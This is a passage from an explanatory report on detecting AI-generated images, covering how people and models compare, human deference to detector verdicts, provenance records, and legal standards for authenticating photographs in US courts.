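| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 48.5% | 5.9% | 14.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.8% | 72.0% | 78.9% |

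People were right 64.8% of the time overall. They had a slight ability to tell Flux 2 Max and Gemini 3 Pro Image fakes from real pictures, flagging about half of those fakes but only 35.8% of the genuine photographs. Tan and colleagues describe people's results on these two models as no better than chance, because people caught about half of the fakes.

The models accepted every genuine photograph and missed most of the fakes from the harder generators, but they could rank the images better than these verdicts suggest. When the researchers combined each verdict with its confidence rating, Gemini 3 Flash rated a synthetic image as more suspicious than a genuine one 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. Three specialised detectors did much worse. The best caught 9.2% of the fakes, but all three date from 2020 to 2023.

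These results will soon be out of date. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that newer multimodal models now beat young adults at this task, though confidence is still a better guide to accuracy in people than in the models.

### How much their errors overlap

Tan and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair of judges' results were correlated across the same images. A correlation of 1 means that two judges were right and wrong on exactly the same images, and 0 means their results were unrelated. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model, and 0.66 to 0.84 between models, even though the models come from three companies.

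The low correlation between people's errors and the models' is encouraging, but it partly reflects luck. There were only about 1.1 human answers per synthetic image, and someone guessing at random would also make errors unrelated to a model's, without adding any information. People's answers on the images the models got wrong are a better test. People were right and most of the models were wrong on 18.8% of the images, and both were wrong on 15.2%. The models' only errors were accepting fakes, so people caught about 55% of the fakes the models missed (18.8 ÷ 34.0). But people also flagged 36% of genuine photographs, so their answers carried some information, but not much.

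This means a combination could work, but Tan and colleagues did not test one, and the simplest version would probably do worse than their best model, Gemini 3 Flash. If one person reviewed every image the model accepted, and flagged images at those rates, recall would rise from 58% to about 81%. But the false positive rate would rise from zero to 36%, which in an insurance office would put more than a third of honest customers under suspicion, and balanced accuracy would fall from 79% to about 73%.

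A reviewer might do better by overruling the model only when very sure. Participants were right 82% of the time at the highest confidence level and about 30% at the second lowest. But many of those confident answers may have been about easy fakes that the models also caught, so the benefit could be small.

Using several models instead of a person would help even less. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic images, compared with about 10% if their errors had been unrelated. Most of this overlap arises because the models all performed poorly on images from the same generators. Even if their errors had been unrelated within each generator's output, all four would have missed about 29% of the synthetic images.

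The most useful differences between people and models are systematic. People wrongly rejected 51.3% of the genuine receipts, often because they mistook creases and warped paper for AI faults, while Gemini 3 Flash was right on 90% of all receipts. But all four models accepted a synthetic picture of burnt toast served with freshly diced tomatoes, which one participant rejected because nobody would put burnt food on a plate with good tomatoes. An office could use such differences to decide whether to give more weight to people or models for each kind of picture, after checking that the differences hold for its own reviewers.

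### What happens when people see the verdict

The participants in that experiment never saw a model's answer. In studies where people do see one, they usually improve but often still do worse than the AI alone.

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment of this kind with videos. Participants gave a first answer, saw a leading detector's estimate, and could then revise. The 304 people recruited for the study went from 66% to 73% correct, while the detector alone got 80% (40 of 50 videos). People's scores rose by 10.4 points on average on the videos the detector got right, and fell by 2.7 points on the ten where it was wrong or undecided.

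Some of the detector's individual mistakes did much more damage. It gave a deepfake of Kim Jong-un a 2% chance of being fake, and after people saw that estimate, the share who identified the deepfake correctly fell from 56% to 34%. They may have done better without help because they knew what Kim looks and sounds like. The study also found that averaging many people's revised answers worked better than the detector or the unaided crowd, but few organisations can show each file to a crowd.

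Video results may not carry over to still pictures. In *Is this real?*, people beat a detector on videos, where they could use movement, but did much worse than a detector on pictures of faces. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), an image study, found an even larger loss from ignoring good advice. It gave people the verdicts of a model that was right 90% of the time and told them its accuracy, but they scored only 65%, 25 points lower than if they had copied every verdict.

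People also respond to worthless advice. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, showed 390 people photographs and synthetic images of faces with verdicts from a pretend detector designed to be right exactly half the time. Participants said on average that they distrusted it. Yet they agreed with its "real" verdicts 67% to 74% of the time and with its "synthetic" verdicts 53% to 63% of the time, depending on the condition. A "real" verdict made them 26 to 35 percentage points more likely to answer "real" than a "synthetic" verdict did.

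Participants followed "real" verdicts more readily than "fake" ones, which is more dangerous when a detector misses many fakes. The study did not measure how people did without advice, so part of the difference may be a general tendency to answer "real".

### Too much deference or too little

These studies seem to disagree about whether people rely on AI too much or too little. Berger and colleagues found that people mostly relied on it too little, and so did *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which tested cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public. When the AI contradicted their first answer, both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

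Radiologists have shown the opposite problem by following AI advice that was wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI ratings attached, some of them deliberately wrong. With wrong ratings, the share of cases that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

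Whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's answer may explain some of the contrast. Someone who has already answered tends to defend that answer, while someone who sees the AI's answer first may use it as a starting point. The tasks also differ. Mammogram ratings have several grades, so a wrong suggestion may be only slightly off, which makes it easier to accept. No study here compares the two orders on AI-generated images.

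The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work, or when they thought well of AI. A review screen that lets people accept the detector's verdict with one click but requires a written justification to overrule it would therefore encourage them to defer to the detector.

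A rise in overall accuracy can hide this problem. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on a range of tasks. With the kinds of assistance they tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even where their overall accuracy rose. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, saw similar behaviour on questions where the AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the AI's own 37.7%. They improved mostly by adopting its correct suggestions. If a reviewer's job is to catch the detector's mistakes, an organisation should measure how many they catch as well as their overall accuracy.

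### Keeping the judgements separate

Berger and colleagues propose hiding the AI's verdict from reviewers. A person and the AI judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The researchers simulated this method by recombining answers people had already given. The method beat showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points.

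Using a second person worked because they had no earlier answer to defend. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, compared with the 34% who adopted correct advice. But the second person also accepted more of the AI's errors, rejecting its wrong answers only 47% of the time. At these rates, the worked example with unrelated errors would produce about 80 correct answers instead of 75, which only matches the detector alone.

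A second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases. A newsroom that checks a few hundred pictures can afford to pay for this, but it would be expensive for a platform. The method also depends on the second person being good at the task. In a dataset of hotel reviews, people could tell genuine reviews from deceptive ones only 51% of the time, and the method sometimes did worse than showing people advice with explanations. Tan and colleagues' participants did not do much better than 51% on images from the newest generators, so a second untrained person would add little.

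A skilled human tie-breaker could add a lot. In the five datasets where Berger and colleagues could compare individuals, weak performers did 17 points better when a strong performer broke ties than when they received AI advice. For images, the tie-breaker would ideally also trace the file and check the location, because a second look at the same pixels has limited value.

### Whether explanations help

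There is only weak evidence that explaining a verdict helps a reviewer know when to distrust it. Berger and colleagues examined 16 sets of results in which the AI gave reasons, and found no consistent improvement in people's ability to tell good advice from bad. Explanations also did not make AI advice more helpful to dermatologists judging skin lesions.

Image detectors pose an additional difficulty because they often use evidence that means nothing to a person. A heat map, a common form of explanation, highlights the areas that most influenced the score. In *Human vs. AI* (2024), a detector responded mainly to fine details and the edges of objects, while people looked at whole objects. The researchers found no significant overlap between the areas each relied on. A reviewer who sees the edge of a table highlighted cannot judge whether it is a sign of AI generation.

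Written reasons are easier to understand but can be uninformative. When GPT-5.1 called one of Tan and colleagues' images real, it gave a stock reason 96% of the time, such as natural textures or no visible AI faults. People gave such reasons for 14% of their "real" answers. Another AI model sorted the reasons into types, so these percentages are approximate. A reviewer can reasonably ignore an explanation that would fit almost any photograph.

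Clearer wording makes explanations more pleasant to read, but it does not necessarily make people more accurate. *LayLens* (2025) rewrote technical explanations of deepfake images in simple language and tested them on 15 people. Participants found the simple versions clearer, and in 80% of responses they said they felt more confident about spotting deepfakes in future. But every picture was manipulated, so the test could not show whether the explanations helped anyone recognise a genuine photograph or a wrong verdict.

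The most promising result comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), in which people checked written claims with various combinations of an AI's verdict, its reasoning and the evidence it had found. Showing only the evidence, alongside search results, raised accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% on claims where the AI was right, and did not reduce accuracy where the AI was wrong. The other forms of help led people to rely on the AI too much. For images, the equivalent evidence would be an earlier copy of the picture or a decoded watermark, which a reviewer can check, but nobody has yet shown that this works equally well.

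### How newsrooms and forensic teams work

Newsrooms that use detectors mostly treat them as a first step. Sofia Rubison, a senior editor at NewsGuard, says the company uses Hive's detector for initial assessments but never relies on a single tool, according to iAfrica. Relying on Hive alone would have given the wrong answer on the café video of Benjamin Netanyahu, which it rated as AI-generated. Reuters settled the question with evidence that didn't come from analysing the file for traces of AI. It matched the background to stock footage of the café, which had also posted its own pictures of the visit.

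In CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025), Emmanuelle Saliba, a former ABC journalist who now works for the detection company GetReal, likewise describes its product as one "layer of confirmation" among several. This is a modest claim about her own employer's product.

When a newsroom's tools disagree or give no clear answer, it can ask specialists. WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects fact-checkers, journalists and civil society groups with experts in image, video and audio forensics. The experts also use detectors, but they know each detector's limits and write an analysis that the newsroom can cite. The service is meant for people who otherwise couldn't reach these experts, often in countries whose languages and public figures are poorly represented in detectors' training data.

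Experts cannot resolve every case either. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak reviewed the Force's cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and found that some experts declined files whose quality was too low for a reliable result, including a video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine. In another case, detectors gave no conclusive result on a walkie-talkie recording from the war in Sudan, because radio speech has different frequencies from the audio in their training data.

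Proving that a file is genuine can be even harder than proving that it is fake. A vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. The experts concluded that the video was authentic but struggled to demonstrate it, because they had no fault to point to, as they might in a manipulated file. A newsroom in this position may do better to look for other recordings of the speech.

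### What reviewers need to see

Fact-checkers often told WITNESS that they struggled to interpret confidence scores. It would help to show, next to the score, how many earlier images with similar scores turned out to be AI-generated.

The reviewer also needs to know the detector's weaknesses, including how often it misses fakes. Zhou, Chen and colleagues told people only about false alarms. People who had not read about the dangers of deepfakes trusted "real" verdicts more when told that the detector wrongly flagged 30% of photographs instead of 3%. They may have assumed that a detector with many false alarms rarely misses a fake. Some detectors have high rates of both errors, so reporting only one rate can mislead people. anlen and Wojciak recommend that tools also state which kinds of manipulation they are meant to find.

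The tool should show image quality on the same screen as the score, because quality affects how far reviewers can trust the score. The software can measure file size and estimate how heavily compressed the image is. If the image is of lower quality than any in the detector's tests, the tool should display a warning before the score, or show no score.

Finally, both the tool and the reviewer need to be able to answer "inconclusive". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in five experiments that AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, although the advice was usually wrong. People with access to it gave more wrong answers and felt more confident about them. Paying them for accuracy helped somewhat, but they still said "I don't know" far less than people without AI. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, multimodal models answered "unsure" only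 nine times out of 5,600, while people did so 5.4% of the time.

Reviewers are more likely to mark an image inconclusive if doing so prompts a further check. Suppose a reviewer records a first impression of "probably real" and then opens the detector's result for a 600-pixel screenshot. The score is 0.62, the tool has a poor record on small edits, and its makers never tested it on screenshots this small. With one click, the reviewer could mark the picture inconclusive and send it to a colleague to look for the original file. If the screen offered only "real" and "AI-generated", the reviewer would have to guess, and the colleague would not see the picture.

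Researchers have tested few of these features on images. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a November study of audiovisual deepfakes, still lists detector probabilities, uncertainty displays and explanations among the features for future experiments to evaluate. Meanwhile, an organisation can run its own trial by adding images of known origin to the queue, including some that the detector gets wrong. It can then compare reviewers' answers with and without the detector's score.

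## Why a detector's verdict does not authenticate an image

Authenticating an image means establishing that it is what someone says it is, to the standard a decision requires. A detector estimates only how the pixels were produced. That estimate may be enough to decide which image a reviewer opens first, but a judge, an editor or a war crimes investigator usually needs to know more.

### The standard depends on the decision

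Putting an AI label on a post is a small, reversible decision for a platform. The label doesn't indicate who took the picture or where, so the platform needs only some evidence of AI use and an acceptable error rate.

A photograph in a criminal trial has to support a much more specific claim, for example that the defendant's car was outside a particular shop on the night of a burglary. The defence can dispute the car, the shop and the night, and someone may go to prison depending on what the court decides. A human rights group that publishes a photograph of a massacre also has to get the place and date right, because it is accusing somebody of a crime, even if no court examines the photograph at first.

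In US law, an item is authentic if it is what the party offering it claims it is. A synthetic image can therefore be an authentic exhibit, for instance when a prosecutor offers it to prove that the defendant made fakes. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), a draft federal rule on AI fabrications exempts deepfakes that a party presents to show that they are fake. In such a case, a detector's verdict that the image is AI-generated would support the exhibit's authenticity.

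### What a perfect detector would leave open

Even a detector that never made a mistake could not establish that a photograph shows what its sender claims. For example, a driver might send an insurer a photograph of a dented door and say another car hit it in a supermarket car park on Tuesday. The detector may correctly find no trace of AI, but the dent may be a year old, the door may belong to another car of the same model, or the driver may have used a hammer. Someone could also have added the dent with ordinary editing software.

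If the detector correctly finds that AI altered the picture, the driver may have faked the dent or only brightened a dark photograph. The insurer has to ask more questions in either case.

The detector's result is evidence of how the pixels arose, but the driver's claim is about a car on a certain day. Connecting the two takes things that a more accurate detector still doesn't supply: a time, a place, a source who can explain the picture, and a chain of custody, which is a record of who has held the file and what they did to it.

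Even if a perfect detector ruled out AI, a photograph might still be staged or misdescribed. Courts managed with that risk for a century, but they relied on a witness or other evidence to connect the photograph to the case. Better detectors are worth wanting because a perfect one would return courts to that familiar position, but courts would still need such evidence.

### One disputed image

Real detectors make mistakes, and their flags can be stronger evidence than their "real" verdicts. If the other evidence makes it equally likely that AI was or wasn't involved in a disputed picture, 2,000 such disputes would involve 1,000 AI images and 1,000 photographs. A detector with the error rates from the million-image example, 60% recall and a 1.57% false positive rate, would flag 600 of the AI images and about 16 of the photographs, so 97% of its flags would be right. It would pass 400 AI images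 and 984 photographs, so 29% of its "real" verdicts would be wrong.

| Chance of AI involvement before the check | After a flag | After a "real" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 81% | 4% |
| 50% | 97% | 29% |
| 90% | 99.7% | 79% |

By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that AI was involved by about 38, while a "real" verdict multiplies them by 0.41. It would take about four "real" verdicts from independent detectors to cancel one flag, but similar detectors are rarely independent.

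The starting probability in the first column can't come from the detector. It depends on everything else known about the case, such as whether the witness is credible and whether anyone had a reason to fake the picture. An expert who leaves it out can badly mislead a jury. An expert who says "The tool wrongly flags only 1.57% of photographs, so there is a 98% chance that this one is fake" is confusing the share of photographs that the tool flags with the share of flagged images that are photographs. If the starting probability was 1%, a flagged picture is still 72% likely to be genuine.

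An investigator can also count the same evidence twice, once in the starting probability and again in the detector's result. If the investigator became suspicious because the picture looked too smooth, and the detector also responds to smoothness, a flag raises the probability of AI generation by less than the table suggests.

### Whether the error rates fit the image

The table also assumes that the detector performs as well on the disputed image as it did in the test. Gemini's rates come from a test on fakes that somebody had already exposed and photographs largely from news organisations. A picture that has passed through three messaging apps may be quite different from these. B-Free's false positive rate, for example, was about nine times as high on miscaptioned photographs from X as it was in that test. If Gemini's false positive rate rose to 20% on such pictures, a flag would raise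 the probability that an image is fake from 50% to 75%, instead of to 97%.

Recall varies even more. In the legal-evidence experiment, an earlier Gemini model caught only 14% of the fakes from Nano Banana Pro. With that recall and a 1.57% false positive rate, a "real" verdict would be almost useless, lowering the chance that an image is fake only from 50% to 47%.

A "real" verdict is even weaker evidence if the forger has access to the same detector. A forger can generate 20 versions of a picture and submit one that they already know will pass. The verdict then provides no evidence that the picture is genuine, whatever recall the developers measured. The owner of a genuine photograph can't do much about this, because their picture would receive the same verdict as the forgery.

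The small size of the test adds little uncertainty. If an image is equally likely to be AI-generated or real before the check, a flag from Gemini would raise the probability that it is AI-generated to between 95% and 99%, across the plausible range of Gemini's false positive rate on similar photographs. The larger uncertainty is whether the disputed image resembles the test images at all, and the test results cannot resolve that.

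### What courts ask of a method

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, and to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges also consider a method's known or potential error rate.

The committee that advises on changes to the federal evidence rules has drafted a Rule 707, which would apply the requirements for expert testimony to AI output that a party offers without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) includes a draft note on what judges should consider. The note covers AI output in general, but most of it applies well to image detectors.

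The question in the note is whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case. For a disputed phone photograph, that requires error rates measured on compressed phone photographs, preferably of similar subjects. Neither a high score on AI art nor a company's advertised accuracy on unspecified images would be enough.

The output should also be reproducible, which is a problem for online detectors because the company may update the software between the investigation and the trial. An examiner therefore needs to keep the exact file and record the detector's version, settings and threshold. A chatbot is a poor choice, since Gemini gave The Intercept conflicting answers about the same picture.

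Courts should consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether the other side can get access to it, and how it works. According to the note, if nobody can explain a process, the court should usually find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. But an expert may overcome this by explaining how the developers trained the system and presenting validation studies with a low error rate. Most detectors would depend on this exception, because their features seldom correspond to anything a person could name. So the validation studies matter most, and the best system in the test above still missed 40% of the AI images.

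Even reliable output is hard to challenge in front of a jury, because a lawyer cannot cross-examine software. The note suggests that judges should warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

State courts have also been sceptical of AI output. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) cites two cases, *Puloka* and *Weber*, in which judges found that AI-generated evidence was not generally accepted. Some states use general acceptance as their test instead of *Daubert*. In *Puloka*, a murder case in Washington state, the defence had used AI software to sharpen a phone video. A lawyer could object to a detector's score on the same ground, since it is also AI output, although neither case was about a detector.

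### The federal rules in late 2026

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. According to the law firm Proskauer's history of the proposal, the public could comment from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026. The advisory committee discussed the comments on May 7, 2026, and in early June the committee above it decided not to act for now. Furman said many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" in the original draft was too broad. Others thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union argued that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

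The revised draft would normally require an expert and allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances. It would also need a new round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start more than three years away.

Rule 901, which governs authentication, has not changed either. Under Rule 901(a), the party offering an item needs only "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party claims. Testimony from someone who knows the scene is usually enough. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the photograph genuine, and the jury then decides how much to believe it.

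The committee has a working draft of a stricter rule for suspected AI fabrications, 901(c), which would work in two steps:

1. The party challenging the item must present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that generative AI fabricated it, wholly or partly.
2. If they do, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

The second step is much harder than the current test. According to the draft note, a witness's testimony will not ordinarily be enough, because the witness may honestly believe a deepfake is real.

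It is unclear how much a detector's flag would help a challenger under this draft. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge. Brinsa's summary of the list includes missing or odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, unexplained edits, gaps in the chain of custody, the lack of an original file, and independent evidence that contradicts the item, but not a detector's score. The list is presumably not exhaustive, but a challenger would be safer with some of those facts as well as a flag.

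A "real" verdict could in principle help the other side at the second step. With the error rates above, if the probability of AI involvement started below about 71%, the verdict would lower it to under 50%, enough to meet the "more likely than not" standard on that point. Judges are also generally free to consider inadmissible evidence when deciding whether to admit something. But the verdict helps only if the error rates fit the image and nobody tried the detector beforehand, and the judge would still have to be satisfied about the place and time.

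The committee doesn't think it needs the draft yet, because courts have reported few such disputes. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges in January 2026 and received 931 responses (45%). Only 15 judges said a party had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. As Brinsa points out, that figure includes only the suspicions that somebody raised. One judge described a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment, though nobody has established that AI made the material. The government later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication came out in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

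On October 15, 2026, the committee heard from a panel of technical experts. OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. Anderson knows the subject well, but she also works on provenance records, the main alternative to detection. She was also making a prediction about generators that do not exist yet. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the rulemaking project, so the low standard of Rule 901(a) will probably remain for some time.

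### How courts have handled real and claimed fakes

One of the earliest documented rulings on synthetic evidence came in a California case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*. Tan and colleagues describe how the court rejected an AI-generated video that supposedly showed a real witness, and sanctioned the people who submitted it. The judge dismissed the whole lawsuit in September 2025. The witness's flat voice and repeated expressions had made the judge suspicious, so a better video might have gone undetected.

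False claims of fabrication are a problem for courts too. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) explains that new, non-binding guidance for Canadian judges takes the same approach. Judges should not accept such a claim just because the technology exists, nor dismiss it out of hand, but decide it on the rest of the evidence.

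US courts also expect lawyers to give a reason for calling evidence fake. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court overturned a judgment for the defendant because the defence lawyer had told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes from the judges' survey that an objection consisting only of the word "deepfake" will fail in most federal courtrooms.

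The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute have published short reference cards for judges, with questions to ask about a suspicious item's source, chain of custody and possible alterations. Most of these questions have to be answered by asking people and checking records, not by running a detector.

### What a provenance record proves

A provenance record can supply some of the history that a detector cannot. The main standard is C2PA, whose records are called Content Credentials. A camera or editing program that supports C2PA writes statements such as which device was used, when, and what edits were made. It also computes a hash of the file and uses a secret key to sign the statements and the hash together. The signer is normally the maker of the camera or software, or a device acting for the maker, not the photographer.

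To check a record, a program recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. If somebody has changed a pixel without adding a new signed entry, the two don't match. The program then checks that the signature is valid and that the signer's certificate comes from an organisation on a trusted list. An editing program can add its own signed entry that refers to the earlier version, so an intact record may show a photograph's history from the camera onwards.

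These records are becoming more common. Google's Pixel 10 was the first smartphone to attach them to pictures from its built-in camera app, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). Google has begun to let people check the records in the Gemini app, which can show whether a file is an unaltered camera original or which tools modified it. Image generators can also attach the records, and Kohli and Richardson announced in November 2025 that pictures from Nano Banana Pro would include them.

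The record is easy to lose. A platform that compresses an uploaded picture typically creates a new file without the record, and so does taking a screenshot. The check then finds nothing, as it would for a picture from an old phone or from a generator that never signed its images. Some systems also put a watermark in the pixels that points to a copy of the record stored elsewhere, which helps if both the watermark and the copy survive.

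A missing record is therefore weak evidence of fabrication, although a court could easily give it too much weight. Capra lists missing metadata and the lack of an original file as possible grounds for a challenge, but many honest witnesses will have only a copy from a messaging app. Brinsa worries that courts will rely on whoever holds a file's history, which favours companies with good archives over a person who has changed phones or fled a war. A judge could reduce that risk by asking why the record is missing before drawing conclusions.

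A valid record also has limits, because its signature shows who made the statements, not that they are true. A dishonest company could sign a synthetic picture as a photograph, and a thief with a stolen key could do the same until the issuer revoked the certificate. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6 III camera after a user showed that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken. An accurate record can also mislead. If someone photographs a synthetic image on a good screen, the camera will correctly record that it took a photograph.

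Meta plans to label signed camera pictures on Instagram, and Tarre's report describes the label as marking them "authentic". "Taken with a camera" would be more accurate, because the signed record doesn't show whether a photograph was staged or miscaptioned.

### Laws on marking and detection tools

The EU and California have passed laws that require AI companies to mark their output. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the results in a machine-readable format, so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. This requirement takes effect on August 2, 2026, though a later amendment gave systems already on the market extra time. It does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must also disclose it, with some exceptions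 for art and satire.

California's AI Transparency Act covers generators with more than a million monthly users. An amendment passed in October 2025 delayed its start from January 2026 to August 2, 2026. Each company must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio its system generates, and offer a free tool that checks for it. From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must show users the provenance data they find in a file and must not knowingly strip it, as far as this is technically feasible. From January 1, 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users record such data when they take a picture.

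If platforms comply, California's 2027 rule should help provenance records survive more often, which would help honest photographers. The free tools are less useful for authentication than their legal name, "AI detection tool", suggests, because each has to recognise only its own company's output. A negative result from one tool therefore doesn't rule out other companies' generators.

Mike Masnick makes a related complaint in an August 2026 post on Techdirt's *deepfakes* page. He argues that the EU law targets a threat that never really materialised and will mostly burden people who use AI properly. The post is mainly about watermarks in text, which may embarrass people who had legitimate help with their writing. His argument is weaker for images, since synthetic pictures do mislead people and a mark catches careless forgers. But he is right that marking mostly affects people who aren't trying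 to hide anything.

### One photograph from source to expert

Suppose an environmental group sues a waste company over a photograph of a lorry tipping drums beside a river. The group says the picture dates from the morning of March 3, and the company says it is AI-generated.

The group starts with the source, a former driver for the company who sent the picture and says he took it from a footbridge. He describes the smell and remembers a second man shouting at him. Under the current Rule 901, his testimony would probably be enough to put the photograph before a jury. He can answer questions under oath, but that doesn't prove he is telling the truth. The company dismissed him in April, so he has a reason to lie.

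The group's copy came through a messaging app, so an examiner asks for the original file. It is still on the driver's phone, with a date, time and coordinates, between two other pictures of the same lorry taken seconds apart. The metadata alone would prove little, because people can change it. The neighbouring pictures are better evidence, since a forger would have to keep the lorry, the drums and the light consistent across all three. The pictures don't establish who owned the lorry or what was in the drums.

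The photograph has no provenance record because the phone is too old to sign its pictures, so the court can't use the missing record to judge whether the photograph is genuine. A valid record would have tied the file to a camera and shown any later edits made with software that supports the standard, but the driver could still have staged the scene.

Next, a researcher checks the location. The bend in the river, a pylon and the bridge railings match satellite images, and the shadows fit about 7.40 on an early March morning. This rules out another river, but someone could still have photographed the empty bank and added the lorry with AI. A tree lying across the path helps date the picture, because council records show that it fell on March 1 and workers removed it on March 4.

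The group runs a detector only after these steps, and it returns "real". If the earlier steps had left a 10% chance of AI involvement, this verdict would lower it to about 4%, assuming the detector's error rates apply to this image. They may not, because a lorry added to a real riverbank would be the sort of partial edit that detectors often miss. A flag would have raised the probability to about 81% and forced the group to look for an explanation, such as AI sharpening on the phone. Given the neighbouring pictures and the fallen tree, a court could still reasonably decide the photograph was genuine.

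The company hires a forensic expert, who takes test pictures with the driver's phone. Every camera sensor has tiny flaws that leave a faint, fixed pattern in its pictures, and the expert looks for that pattern in the disputed file, particularly around the lorry. If the pattern is there and undisturbed, the file very probably came from this phone and the lorry was probably not added later. If it is missing around the lorry, the company has a specific reason to allege an edit. Modern phones process pictures so heavily that the result may be inconclusive, and a careful expert will say so.

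Even a clear result would not settle the main question in the lawsuit, which is whether the company dumped toxic waste. The photograph can't show what was in the drums or who sent the lorry. The group would need the lorry's tracking records and soil samples from the riverbank. If the records show that the lorry was at the river at 7.40 on March 3, they would also support the photograph better than another detector could.
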